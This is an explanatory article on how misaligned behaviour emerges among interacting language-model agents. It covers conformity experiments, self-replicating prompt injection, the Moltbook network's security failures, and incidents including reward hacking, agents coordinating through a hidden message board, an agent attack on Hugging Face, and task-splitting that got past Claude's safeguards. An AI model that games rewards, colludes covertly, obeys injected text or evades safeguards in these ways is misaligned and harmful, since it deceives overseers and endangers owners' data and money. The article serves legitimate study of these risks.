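# How misaligned behaviour emerges in groups of interacting AI agents

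## What it means for a group of AI agents to be misaligned

A group of AI agents is misaligned when the combined result of their actions goes against what their operators, or the people affected, want. This became a practical concern in 2025 and 2026, as companies and private users began running large numbers of language-model agents that read each other's output, share files and trade. A group can be misaligned even if each agent passed every test alone. Agents can also appear to be conspiring when they are only doing the same thing at the same time.

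### Agents, instances and the places where they meet

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can also take actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, breaks the loop into three steps. The model plans a move, acts through a tool such as a web browser, and observes the result, then starts again. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the instructions (the prompt), carries out the model's tool calls, stores its memory and sets limits, for instance by holding an action until a person approves it. Two agents with the same model can therefore behave quite differently if, for example, one has a cautious prompt and access to a calendar, while the other has a careless prompt and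 access to a bank account.

An instance is one running copy of a model. An operator can start hundreds of instances, each with its own task and memory. They still share dispositions, because training gave every copy the same internal numbers. Reid and colleagues point out that a single flaw is therefore repeated in every instance, which does not happen in a human workforce.

Agents can meet through direct messages, as when one agent hands part of a job to another, or through shared files. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted companies and found that few had connected their agents on purpose, but that agents working for different employees could encounter each other in the same documents, calendars and codebases. Agents also meet in markets and on common websites, the best known of which is Moltbook, a social network for agents. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent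 LLM Commerce* (2026) simulated a market in which agents traded by email for separate owners. The researchers' main classifier marked 12.6% of the emails as containing false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats, although the market was not set up to provoke them.

Agents can affect each other without exchanging messages. The preprint version of the Australian framework, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), gives the example of an agent that adds a tool to a public registry, where other agents find it and use it. If the tool is faulty, the agents that use it are exposed to the fault.

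### Who judges

Whether a group of agents is misaligned depends on the outcome the group produces, so a group can be misaligned even when some of its members behave well. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same business tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In the consulting teams, some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal, but the other agents stopped emailing them and kept working. As a result, the teams were less likely to refuse than the single agents.

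Shen and colleagues judged these outcomes by the standard that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. They say that this measures departure from a specification, not ethics more broadly. Other judges might disagree with that standard and with one another. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes task success, user preferences and general human values, and uses an imagined earthquake to show how these conflict. Agents for a charity, two governments and a logistics company must deliver medical aid together. The charity wants aid to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens served first, and the company wants low costs. If aid arrives quickly but goes first to one country's citizens, that government gets what it wanted while injured people across the border are failed, even though no agent has disobeyed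 anyone. This is the reason to consider what the people affected want, as well as what the operators want.

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) instead call a group misaligned when interaction drives it away from the position it would reach from an even split. For example, fifty agents whose model leans towards opinion A may settle on B if most of them start at B. This definition is precise and makes misalignment easy to measure, but it includes cases where B may be harmless or even the better view. Their experiments provide evidence about whether a group can be moved, but a human still has to judge whether its new position is bad.

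### Four explanations

When many agents do something their operators did not want, the simplest explanation is that people directed them to do it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it labels GTG-1002 had used Claude for cyber-espionage. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, recounts that the group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and pass them to other instances. Dividing the work helped the operation get past Claude's safeguards, but people had chosen its aim from the start.

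An attacker may instead have taken over agents that belong to someone else, usually through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and take it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains a hidden line asking for approval. David C thinks developers may never fully fix this weakness, because a model does not internally separate instructions from data. It receives one stretch of text and predicts what comes next. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against the most resistant model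 to 8.5% against the least. These rates are less reassuring for a group than for a single agent, because text that works on one instance of a model may well work on every other instance that reads it.

The third possibility is a common cause, where a shared model, prompt or environment makes many agents act alike. Each would have done the same with no other agent present. Anderson's example of a shared environment is an AI company's central code repository. If something in it sets off bad behaviour in one agent, it may do so in every agent that works there.

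Reward hacking is often such a cause. An agent reward hacks when it gets a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend. In an early case retold in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a program steering a boat in a racing game kept circling to collect bonus items and never finished the race. Developers can check whether a program passes its tests more easily than whether it does what they meant. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that training reinforces a shortcut that earns the reward just as it reinforces a real solution. Recent models still reward hack. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had tested in the same harness. If a thousand instances of such a model faced the same hard test, they could take the same shortcut without any contact with each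 other.

Finally, the agents may have changed one another's behaviour. One agent may act and others follow when they see it, or one may find a method that the rest copy. The interaction effect is the part of a group's behaviour that disappears when the same agents face the same situation separately.

It is hard to tell from records alone whether agents influenced each other or acted alike because of a common cause. Researchers studying human networks met this problem long before AI agents existed. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates it with the parent's question about whether a child would follow a friend off a bridge. If Ian jumps after Joey, Joey may have inspired him, the two may have become friends because they both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing under them. Shalizi and Thomas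 prove that when the traits behind a friendship are unobserved, influence and similarity cannot be separated using data on who knew whom and who did what, without strong extra assumptions. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes similarity and shared surroundings as nearly ubiquitous problems. The distinction matters in practice because holding Joey back stops Ian from jumping only if Ian would have jumped because of Joey's example. The problem is worse with instances of one model, because they are more alike than any two friends.

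More than one of these explanations can apply at once. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, set up groups of 12 agents that had to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and replaced some of them with agents that always chose to dismiss. The honest agents dismissed a borderline alert with an average probability of 0.61 when two agents were planted and 0.68 when five were. The attack worked through peer influence, but the human designers also contributed by writing a prompt that rewarded agents for matching their partners. Anderson suspects a mixture of causes behind the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face, since the agents were probably looking for ways to cheat before they found one another.

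### Running the same agents apart

Nobody can send Ian back to face the bridge without Joey. With agents, an investigator can do almost exactly that.

Suppose 500 agents each break a certain rule 1% of the time when tested alone. If they act independently, about 5 should break it, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 2.2. If 450 break it instead, chance cannot explain the difference, but the agents may still not have influenced each other. The real situation may have contained something the test lacked, such as a new prompt or an impossible deadline, that made each agent more likely to break the rule.

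The investigator therefore starts 500 fresh copies with the same model, prompts, tools, files and task, and closes every channel between them. If about 450 break the rule again, their shared situation was enough to cause it without contact. If about 5 do, the other 445 violations depended on contact. If 200 do, the situation raised the count from 5 to 200 and contact raised it from 200 to 450. That result would not show which agents had followed others, because the situation and contact can both influence the same agent.

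If each of the 500 agents has a 1% chance of breaking the rule unprompted, the chance that none does is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. In nearly every run, then, at least one agent breaks it without seeing another agent do so. If the others tend to copy what they see, contact could turn 5 rule-breakers into 450, and behaviour that shows up once in a hundred tests of a single agent becomes the normal result for the group.

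The comparison does not rule out people or attackers as the cause. If every owner gave the same bad instruction, or if all the agents read a file containing an attacker's text, the isolated copies receive it too, and 450 of them break the rule. The investigator has to remove the instruction or text and run the copies again. If agents pass an injected text to each other, few break the rule in isolation but many do when run together. Ordinary imitation produces the same pattern, so the investigator can distinguish the two only by reading the messages.

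Magistrali and Shani compared how agents handled two alerts that differed in one minor record. A lone agent's probability of dismissing the alert differed by only 0.043 between the two. In groups of honest agents that saw each other's choices but not their reasons, the gap grew to 0.28 in the opposite direction. When the agents could also read each other's reasons, the gap almost disappeared. The prompt told agents to match each other, so the experiment measures how instructed conformity affects a close decision and provides little evidence about agents without that instruction.

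Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) report the closest result to the worked example in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*. They gave identical copies of one model private briefings on a budget question, then let some groups of eight talk for 30 rounds and kept others apart. Each copy answered a short personality questionnaire, unrelated to the budget, at the start and at the end. In both scenarios tested, the answers of copies that had talked shifted further than those of copies kept apart, by about 0.92 points summed over five traits. This is a small difference, about 0.18 points per trait, and it is in questionnaire answers, not rule-breaking.

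Zheng and colleagues then added copies that worked alone for the same number of rounds, writing only for themselves. These showed about three quarters of the extra shift. The remaining 0.23 points in one scenario and 0.20 in the other were too small to distinguish from chance with so few runs. Much of what looked like social influence may therefore have come from the amount of text the agents produced. In the worked example, too, the isolated agents need to do as much work as the connected ones, or the investigator will mistake an effect of the extra work for an effect of contact.

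Zheng and colleagues also treat each interacting group as one observation. If 449 agents follow one early rule-breaker, that is a single event, and the next run might end with four rule-breakers. Running the connected group only once therefore gives a sample of one, however many agents are in it.

Another check keeps the channels open and varies the agents' starting estimates. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, started groups of agents from different estimates of a known fact, such as the share of the Earth's surface that is water. Groups running on the Qwen model ended near the true 71% whether they started at 15% or 90%, so their agreement came from the model's prior knowledge. Groups running on DeepSeek stayed close to their starting average, whatever it was. An observer who saw only one group reach agreement could not have known which of these had happened.

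### Why the behaviour shows before its cause

Outside the laboratory, investigators seldom have what they need to rerun the agents. They can often see the outcome, such as a post, a trade or a break-in, but the agents' owners hold the prompts and memories, and the developer holds the details of training. Reid and colleagues note that even within one organisation, the record of a joint task is scattered across the separate contexts of many agents. The developer may itself learn of the behaviour from its effects. By Rogero's account, OpenAI noticed that its agents were misusing an internal system only when the system crashed in early July 2026. In late August, five weeks after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anderson wrote that it was still unclear how much alignment training the models involved had received.

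## Up to the end of 2025: warnings and first experiments

Until the end of 2025, language-model agents seldom interacted outside controlled settings, so researchers had few real cases to investigate. They had to work out what might go wrong from simpler software that already interacted, such as pricing algorithms, and from their own small experiments with groups of agents.

### Three kinds of failure

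*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorted the possible failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Agents with the same goal can still fail through miscoordination, when their actions do not fit together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the model GPT-3.5 on the American rule that drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. On the same simulated road, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, although each followed its own rule correctly. Copies without this training failed in 2 of 40.

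When agents' goals only partly overlap, the failure is conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define broadly as any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. In a test called GovSim, groups of agents drew on a shared resource, such as a fishing lake, that would collapse if they took too much. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

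Agents collude when they cooperate in settings where people want them to compete. Adaptive pricing software became widespread at German petrol stations in 2017, and margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues read this as a strong sign that the algorithms had adapted to jointly keep prices high. The programs were far simpler than language-model agents, but this happened in a real market, where drivers paid the higher prices.

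Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. One is information asymmetry, where an agent knows things that others do not. Another is an agent's inability to make promises that others can rely on. Selection pressure works more slowly. If developers and customers keep the agents that outdo their rivals, they may end up with more aggressive or deceptive ones. A larger network of agents also gives attackers more places to get in.

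Two other factors, network effects and destabilising dynamics, arise as agents react to each other. Network effects include errors that grow as they pass along a chain. When Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Destabilising dynamics are feedback loops, such as when two simple pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting to each other in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million.

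Hammond and colleagues also count as network effects the failures that agents share because they run on similar models. The warnings of 2025 therefore already covered common causes as well as influence between agents, but the list of factors does not explain how to tell which one produced a particular failure.

### Goals and abilities that no member has

The remaining risk factor, which Hammond and colleagues call emergent agency, is that a group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has. The evidence for such abilities was much better than the evidence for such goals.

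Combining two models can produce abilities that neither has alone. Jones and colleagues divided harmful coding tasks between a capable model that refused harmful requests and a weaker model that had lost its safeguards. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time. The harmful aim, however, came from the person who combined them.

Hammond and colleagues adopt a test for goals from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has a goal when supposing so helps to predict what it will do. A single termite cannot build a mound, and supposing that it wants one does not help to predict its movements. Supposing that the colony aims to build mounds, however, predicts the colony's behaviour well. Their AI example is a set of moderation programs on a social network. Each program only raises engagement or filters out content that users dislike,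 but together they steadily push users' politics in one direction.

The moderation programs are imaginary. Hammond and colleagues say in a footnote that they know of no case of collective agency among advanced agents, and emergent agency is the only risk factor for which they give no case study. Dennett's test is also easy to pass. Isolated instances that all took the same shortcut would pass it, even if none had influenced another.

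Hammond and colleagues recommended testing groups of models, because developers were testing models one at a time even though they expected the models to work together.

### The view from security

In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) approached the same problem by asking how an attacker could use many agents or target them. He had also contributed to the work of Hammond and colleagues, so the two warnings are not independent.

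Some of the threats Schroeder de Witt describes rely on the number of agents. In a swarm attack, many weak agents overwhelm a target, or each collects a harmless-looking piece of information that becomes sensitive when the pieces are combined. Other threats rely on a division of labour, as in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Schroeder de Witt points out that when several agents have each done an innocuous part, it is very hard to say which was responsible. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, people directed many agents to do harm in this way.

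Agents may also hide their coordination. In an illustration at the start of the paper, two agents talk to a human user on a shared message board. The conversation looks innocent to an overseer, but the agents are passing each other hidden messages and deceiving the user. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board, as Anderson recounts. One important difference is that somebody has tampered with both agents in the illustration beforehand.

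Schroeder de Witt also warned that harmful behaviour could arise without an attacker. His main example is a 2019 OpenAI experiment in which programs playing hide-and-seek learned to use ramps and boxes to gain an advantage. The programs developed these tricks over a long period of training against each other, so the experiment is weak evidence about language-model agents that meet only after training.

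An experiment by Hammond and colleagues comes closer to language-model agents. They trained a small model on 120 invented documents that mentioned how language models can be manipulated, then asked it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it was told that the scorer was another language model, and never when it was told that the scorer was human. Nobody had asked it to manipulate the scorer, but it had picked up the idea from the training documents.

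Schroeder de Witt saw no defence without a serious drawback. If every agent has to assume that its teammates might be working against it, the team loses the benefit of cooperating.

### The naming game

An experiment can answer whether a group can acquire a preference that its members lack. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used a naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people settle on a shared word. *Science Advances* published the paper in 2025.

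A typical group had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, a program drew two of them at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The program shuffled the list for every agent at every encounter, so a letter's position could not give it an advantage.

Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters, with both players' letters and the points, and this memory started empty. The prompt described a game between two players and did not mention a larger group, so an agent had a reason to match its partner but no reason to seek agreement among all 24 agents.

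The agents still came to agree on one letter. At first most pairs picked different letters, because there were ten to choose from and the agents had no earlier rounds to learn from, but a few pairs matched by chance. In a version with only two letters, agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. A letter with a small lead therefore produced more matches and gained more users, until nearly every agent chose it. Three of the four models reached a shared letter by about the fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

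Some letters won more often than others, although all were equally good. Individual bias partly explains this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A immediately, and the groups settled on A. But some letters also won more often when individual agents had no favourite.

To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. Agents with empty memories picked the two about equally often, with no statistically significant preference in any model, but the groups still favoured M.

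| Model | First picks that were M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | 0 of 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

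For Llama 3.1, Ashery and colleagues traced the preference for M to the third encounter. The first two choices were close to even, and the preference appeared among agents that had failed to match their partners twice. Those that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the third choice was M 56% of the time. After that, agents encountered M more often, matched on it more often and kept choosing it.

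Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that can arise without individual bias. That is true of agents with empty memories, but the lopsided response to two misses belongs to each agent, and anyone could detect it by giving a single agent an invented history. In the group, the agents' interactions create these histories. Testing an agent with an empty memory would not reveal the preference, and after one encounter the choices were still so even, with Q marginally ahead, that nobody could have predicted the winner from them.

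Whether a group has a strong preference, as in the two unanimous rows of the table, depends on the model and the pair of options. Claude's groups chose M in 26 of 40 runs, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. Llama 3 groups chose F over J in 24 of 40 runs, which is well within chance, but chose X over Y in all 40. There was no obvious way to tell in advance which pairs would produce a strong preference.

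### How many it takes to overturn a convention

The last two columns of the table come from a further experiment. Ashery and colleagues started groups in full agreement, with every memory showing only the agreed letter, then added committed agents that always played the other letter. With too few committed agents, the group stayed mixed, but past a tipping point all the other agents switched to their letter.

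For Claude, the tipping point was 5 of 24 agents in either direction, close to the 25% that an earlier experiment had found for people. For the other models, it depended heavily on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups that started with Q drifted to M without any committed agents. In Llama 2 groups, 16 of 24 agents, a majority, had to be committed before the rest gave up M.

These numbers do not support a general rule such as "a quarter of the group is enough". The figures for Llama 3 are not strictly comparable with the rest, because its groups had 48 agents with memories of three encounters, and Ashery and colleagues ran each condition only three times. A committed agent can fill a shorter memory sooner, which may be one reason a single agent overturned Q. Flint and colleagues later examined how group size changes such outcomes.

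The experiment is good evidence that agents running on the same model can together settle on a convention that testing fresh agents separately would not predict. It is weaker evidence about harmful behaviour, because the prompt rewarded matching and a group's choice of Q or M affected nothing except the points. The prompt that Magistrali and Shani later used for their security alerts also rewarded matching. Ashery and colleagues left conventions that matter to people, such as norms about gender or race, for future work.

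### Prompts that copy themselves

Agents in the naming game influence one another through ordinary choices, but an attacker can also write text to influence a group. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) extended prompt injection from one agent to many, using an injected instruction that also caused each agent that read it to pass it on, so that it spread much like a computer virus. They found groups of agents highly susceptible, even when the agents did not share all their messages.

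In related work summarised by Hammond and colleagues, Gu and colleagues simulated a network of up to a million agents. A single manipulated image spread through routine exchanges, and the number of steps needed to reach every agent grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, for instance, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. With spread this fast, an operator who waits for a second or third report before acting may be too late.

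Lee and Tiwari also proposed a defence called LLM Tagging and found that it greatly reduced the spread when combined with existing safeguards. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) later tested 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system and found that four design changes cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

Such an outbreak needs both an attacker and contact between agents, so neither is the sole cause of the damage. It can happen without any change in the agents' dispositions.

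### An existing network of agents

The work described so far used agents that researchers had assembled. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, instead analysed Chirper.ai, an existing social network on which language models write the posts. Their data covered a year, with 7 million posts and interactions among 32,000 agents.

Hashemi and Macy found that agents tended to connect with similar agents, which sociologists call homophily, and that agents influenced one another. Both are also true of human networks. However, the pattern of interactions around toxic posts did not resemble the pattern among people. They also studied the political leanings of the posts and how polarised the community was. As a remedy, they proposed reminding each agent to avoid harmful posting, and they reported that this worked.

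The record of posts is large, but the proof by Shalizi and Thomas still applies to it, so any estimate of influence on Chirper.ai depends on assumptions about why the agents connected. Hashemi and Macy also studied only harm in what agents wrote, which is a different problem from agents that can send their owners' files or money somewhere.

### What was still missing

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 19 December 2025) still described research on the subject as just beginning. The paper worked from two invented scenarios. In one, trading agents in an electricity grid follow each other or collude. In the other, agents in a welfare system end up giving people an implicit social score. Scenarios were a reasonable method at the time because there were few incidents to study.

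The experiments showed that several of the feared effects were possible, but not how common they would be, because the researchers had chosen the conditions that produced them. Ashery and colleagues decided which agents met and what reward they got for a match, and Lee and Tiwari wrote the infectious prompt. Outside the laboratory, agents would have different owners, models and instructions, and often no reason to agree with one another, which might make a group harder to sway. They would also have tools, long memories and less supervision, which might make the group more dangerous. Nobody could tell which of these differences would matter more without observing many agents that private owners had set up for their own purposes, and at the end of 2025 no researcher had such a population to observe.

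## Early 2026: easy-to-run agents, weak security and the Moltbook network

On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and people may only watch. Most of its agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets private users keep an agent running on their own computers. Both the site and the software had serious security weaknesses. Researchers could now watch thousands of agents they had not set up themselves, but they often could not tell whether an agent, its owner or an intruder had written a post.

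### How OpenClaw keeps an agent running

OpenClaw is a harness that Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, first published in November 2025. He changed its name several times, so early reports call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. A user downloads the program, connects it to a language model such as Claude or GPT, and sends it requests through an ordinary messaging app. Its tasks include managing calendars, shopping online, reading files and writing emails (Ma, 2026, *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together*).

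It can do these things because it has the user's own access. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026), a study of OpenClaw agents, notes that an agent on a personal computer can by default reach every file, password and service on it. These agents normally ask permission before running a command. Cohney (2026) writes in *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI* that this makes them so slow that many users switch the requests off.

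A language model retains nothing between conversations, so OpenClaw stores the agent's memory in text files. One file describes the agent's personality, others contain its working instructions and facts about its owner, and a daily log records what it did. OpenClaw adds the main files to the model's prompt at every turn. The agent can edit all of them, including its instructions. It may therefore act differently after a month of use because of something it read and wrote down, even though the model itself has not changed.

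Users extend an agent with skills, which are folders of instructions for a particular job, often including code. They can download skills from a public site called ClawHub.

The heartbeat is a timer that wakes the agent without a human prompt. Every 30 minutes by default, OpenClaw prompts the model to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. If there is nothing to do, the model returns a fixed reply that OpenClaw hides from the owner. Otherwise it can answer an email, run a program or message the owner. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied rarely scheduled tasks for themselves and kept asking for detailed instructions, even when told to act on their own. An agent's actions at a heartbeat seem to depend largely on what somebody has put on its checklist.

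Simon Willison, a British software developer, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages out. An OpenClaw agent usually meets all three conditions, so a stranger's text can lead it to send out its owner's private data. The security company Palo Alto Networks, which Ma quotes, considers memory a fourth danger. An agent may store several pieces of text that each look harmless and only later act on them in combination.

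### How Moltbook plugged into OpenClaw

An owner connected an agent to Moltbook by giving it the site's skill file. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a study by the security research group Zenity Labs, describes how this worked. The file lists the commands for reading, posting and voting, and recommends adding Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat checklist. At each heartbeat, the agent then fetches a second file and follows its instructions, which suggest checking private messages every time, looking at the feed every few hours and posting when there is something to share. But Zenity Labs reports that agents on the default settings fetched the 15 newest posts every half hour.

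At that rate an agent reads up to 720 posts a day from strangers. The posts go into the same prompt as the owner's instructions, so any post could carry a prompt injection. The agent may respond with a comment or use any other tool it has, such as its owner's email. Other agents can fetch the comment at their next heartbeats, and no step requires a person to act.

Moltbook's agents could therefore influence one another, but they also had much in common. They used the same skill file and default feed, and many probably ran on the same few models. The site's most popular posts had between 43,000 and 113,000 comments, which Zenity Labs attributes to a ranking problem rather than a large, lively crowd. The ranking had stopped moving old posts down, and some had stayed at the top for more than 17 days, so agents fetched the same few posts at successive heartbeats and commented again.

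### The first weeks

Two days after Moltbook opened, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, put the number of agents at 150,000. Ma mentions some mundane posts, including advice on automating Android phones and a complaint about an agent's owner. In stranger posts, one agent claimed to have a sister, and another called for private spaces where neither people nor the server could read what agents wrote. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, describes invented religions, manifestos against humanity and plots to bring about human extinction.

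People also saw a chance to make money. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% in a day. Cohney writes that within hours agents were promoting cryptocurrencies, and that swarms of accounts existed only to push posts up the rankings.

Observers disagreed about what was happening on Moltbook. Elon Musk called it the very early stages of the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI progress escapes human control. Karpathy thought a network of so many capable agents was unprecedented and its later effects hard to predict. He was unsure that it was heading for a coordinated machine uprising, but more certain that it was a security disaster. Willison said the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school, pointed out that Moltbook gave many agents a shared fictional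 setting, which would make role-play hard to distinguish from other behaviour. Cohney suspected that people were heavily involved in creating the religions, since an owner can write a creed into an agent's personality file.

These readings imply different causes. If Willison was right, the agents' training data was a common cause of their behaviour. Mollick's shared setting requires contact between agents, because one has to begin a story before another can continue it. In Cohney's account, the owners were responsible. These judgements were based on reading posts in the first days, before anyone had run the same agents in isolation. Researchers later tried to measure how much of the content had been directed by people.

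The posts that became famous were also unusual. *No Agent's Land*, an essay, reprints and annotates a study by the AI security company 10a Labs, which collected 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days. Of these, 5,161 (about 2%) drew more than 50 comments. About a quarter of this busier group dealt with practical matters such as automation and debugging, and about one in twenty with the ethics and philosophy of AI. The philosophical posts attracted more engagement than their number would suggest, so visitors were more likely to see them.

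A manifesto on a discussion site does little harm by itself. The scams were more serious because an agent that fell for one could lose its owner's money or passwords.

### How many agents there were

Reports of Moltbook's size range from about a thousand agents to 2.9 million, mostly because they count different things. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), one of the larger studies of activity on the site, covers more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

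| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | Agents on the site on 30 January, according to Karpathy | Ma |
| 1.5 million | Registered agents in early February | Nolan |
| 17,000 | People behind those 1.5 million | Nolan |
| 2.6 million | Agents registered in the "first weeks" | Shapira and colleagues |
| 39,500 | Accounts that posted between 28 January and 13 February | *No Agent's Land* |
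| 185,000 | Active agents behind the 4 million posts and 19 million comments | De Marzo, Marin and Garcia |
| Over 1,000 | Internet addresses from which agents opened a planted link within a week | Zenity Labs |

The largest figures are counts of registrations, which were easy to make in bulk. Gal Nagli, a researcher at the security company Wiz, told Nolan that he could register a million agents in minutes. Wiz's figures give an average of 88 agents per owner, although a few people may have held most of them. By June, Moltbook claimed 2.9 million registered agents but only about 207,000 "human-verified" ones.

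The middle figures count accounts that posted or commented. The 39,500 accounts that posted in the first 17 days equal less than 3% of the 1.5 million registered in early February. The figure of 185,000 is higher because it comes from a much larger collection of posts and also includes comments. AI agents did not necessarily run all of these accounts, since a person or a simple script could also operate one.

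The smallest figure is a lower limit because Zenity Labs could count only agents that fetched one of its posts and then opened the link, and spam often buried new posts within minutes. Several agents may also share an internet address. The most defensible estimate is that tens of thousands of accounts were posting in the first weeks, out of well over a million registered. An observer who took each account for an independent agent could mistake the activity of one person with 88 accounts for a movement of many agents.

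### Security failures that also destroyed evidence

Schlicht said he had written none of Moltbook's code and had directed an AI assistant to build it. On 31 January news broke that outsiders could take control of any agent on the site through an unsecured database. Moltbook went offline to fix the flaw and replaced every agent's access key. Wiz, which also investigated, found that the database held about 1.5 million such keys, along with tens of thousands of email addresses and agents' private messages. Nolan reports that anyone who found the flaw could have posted as a well-known agent or rewritten existing posts.

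This put agents at risk because an intruder could place instructions in a trusted account, where other agents would fetch them at their next heartbeat. It also made the record unreliable, since a post under an agent's name could have been written or altered by someone else. Wiz showed that outsiders could do this, not that they did so often. But the vulnerability existed when the religions and manifestos appeared, so readers cannot rule out tampering from the posts alone.

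Malicious skills caused a similar problem on the owners' computers. Nolan reports that within days somebody had uploaded 14 fake skills to ClawHub. They posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and infected the computers of people who installed them, and one reached the site's front page. Cohney describes agents that downloaded a skill that led them to install password-stealing software. A program with that much access could also change an agent's instructions and memory. If the agent later misbehaves, the cause may be the model, the owner or whoever wrote the skill, and the skill could have altered the files an investigator would check.

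The posts themselves were a third problem. 10a Labs used a language model to sort all 228,684 posts by type of harm and classed 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were toxic or manipulative, and 10a Labs warns that its "manipulative" category may include too much. The count of explicitly malicious posts, 3,378 or about 1.5% of the total, is more reliable because a security expert checked posts of this kind by hand.

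10a Labs grouped the malicious material into 74 classes, including attempts to steal passwords and to get agents to run commands on their owners' machines, send their internet traffic through strangers' servers or install untrusted skills. The number 74 measures the variety of the attempts, not how many succeeded. Much of the harmful material appeared in ordinary discussions of trading and agent tools, so an agent could encounter it without visiting a disreputable part of the site.

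Zenity Labs tested whether agents would act on what they read. In less than a week, its posts led agents at more than 1,000 internet addresses in over 70 countries to open a harmless link. Zenity Labs did not know how many agents had seen the posts, so the success rate is unknown. In its own trials, agents largely ignored simple prompt injections. Some agents on Moltbook republished variations of the posts, which suggests that text could spread from agent to agent without further effort by its author, but Zenity Labs gives only three examples. It found no sign of agents collaborating on a large scale without human direction.

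When an agent obeys a malicious post, it acts from its own account and machine, often using its owner's password. To the person affected, the action looks like something the agent or its owner did. By then, the post that prompted it may be buried under thousands of others. If the agent first stored the text in its memory, it may act days after reading the post.

A few people could also decide what most agents read. 10a Labs identified two coordinated spam campaigns, with a peak of about 5,000 posts in one minute. Two agents that began promoting the same coin on the same day might have copied each other or read the same spam in their feeds.

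10a Labs argues that its findings hold whether agents or people wrote the posts. This is true of the danger to owners, since malicious text does the same damage either way, but explaining how the group behaved requires knowing who wrote the posts. The essay surrounding the study in *No Agent's Land* goes further and describes the agents as a population whose obedience is not fixed, because each may accept instructions from its owner, the platform or whoever posts next. This is more an interpretation than a finding, but it fits how the heartbeat puts all three sets of instructions into one prompt.

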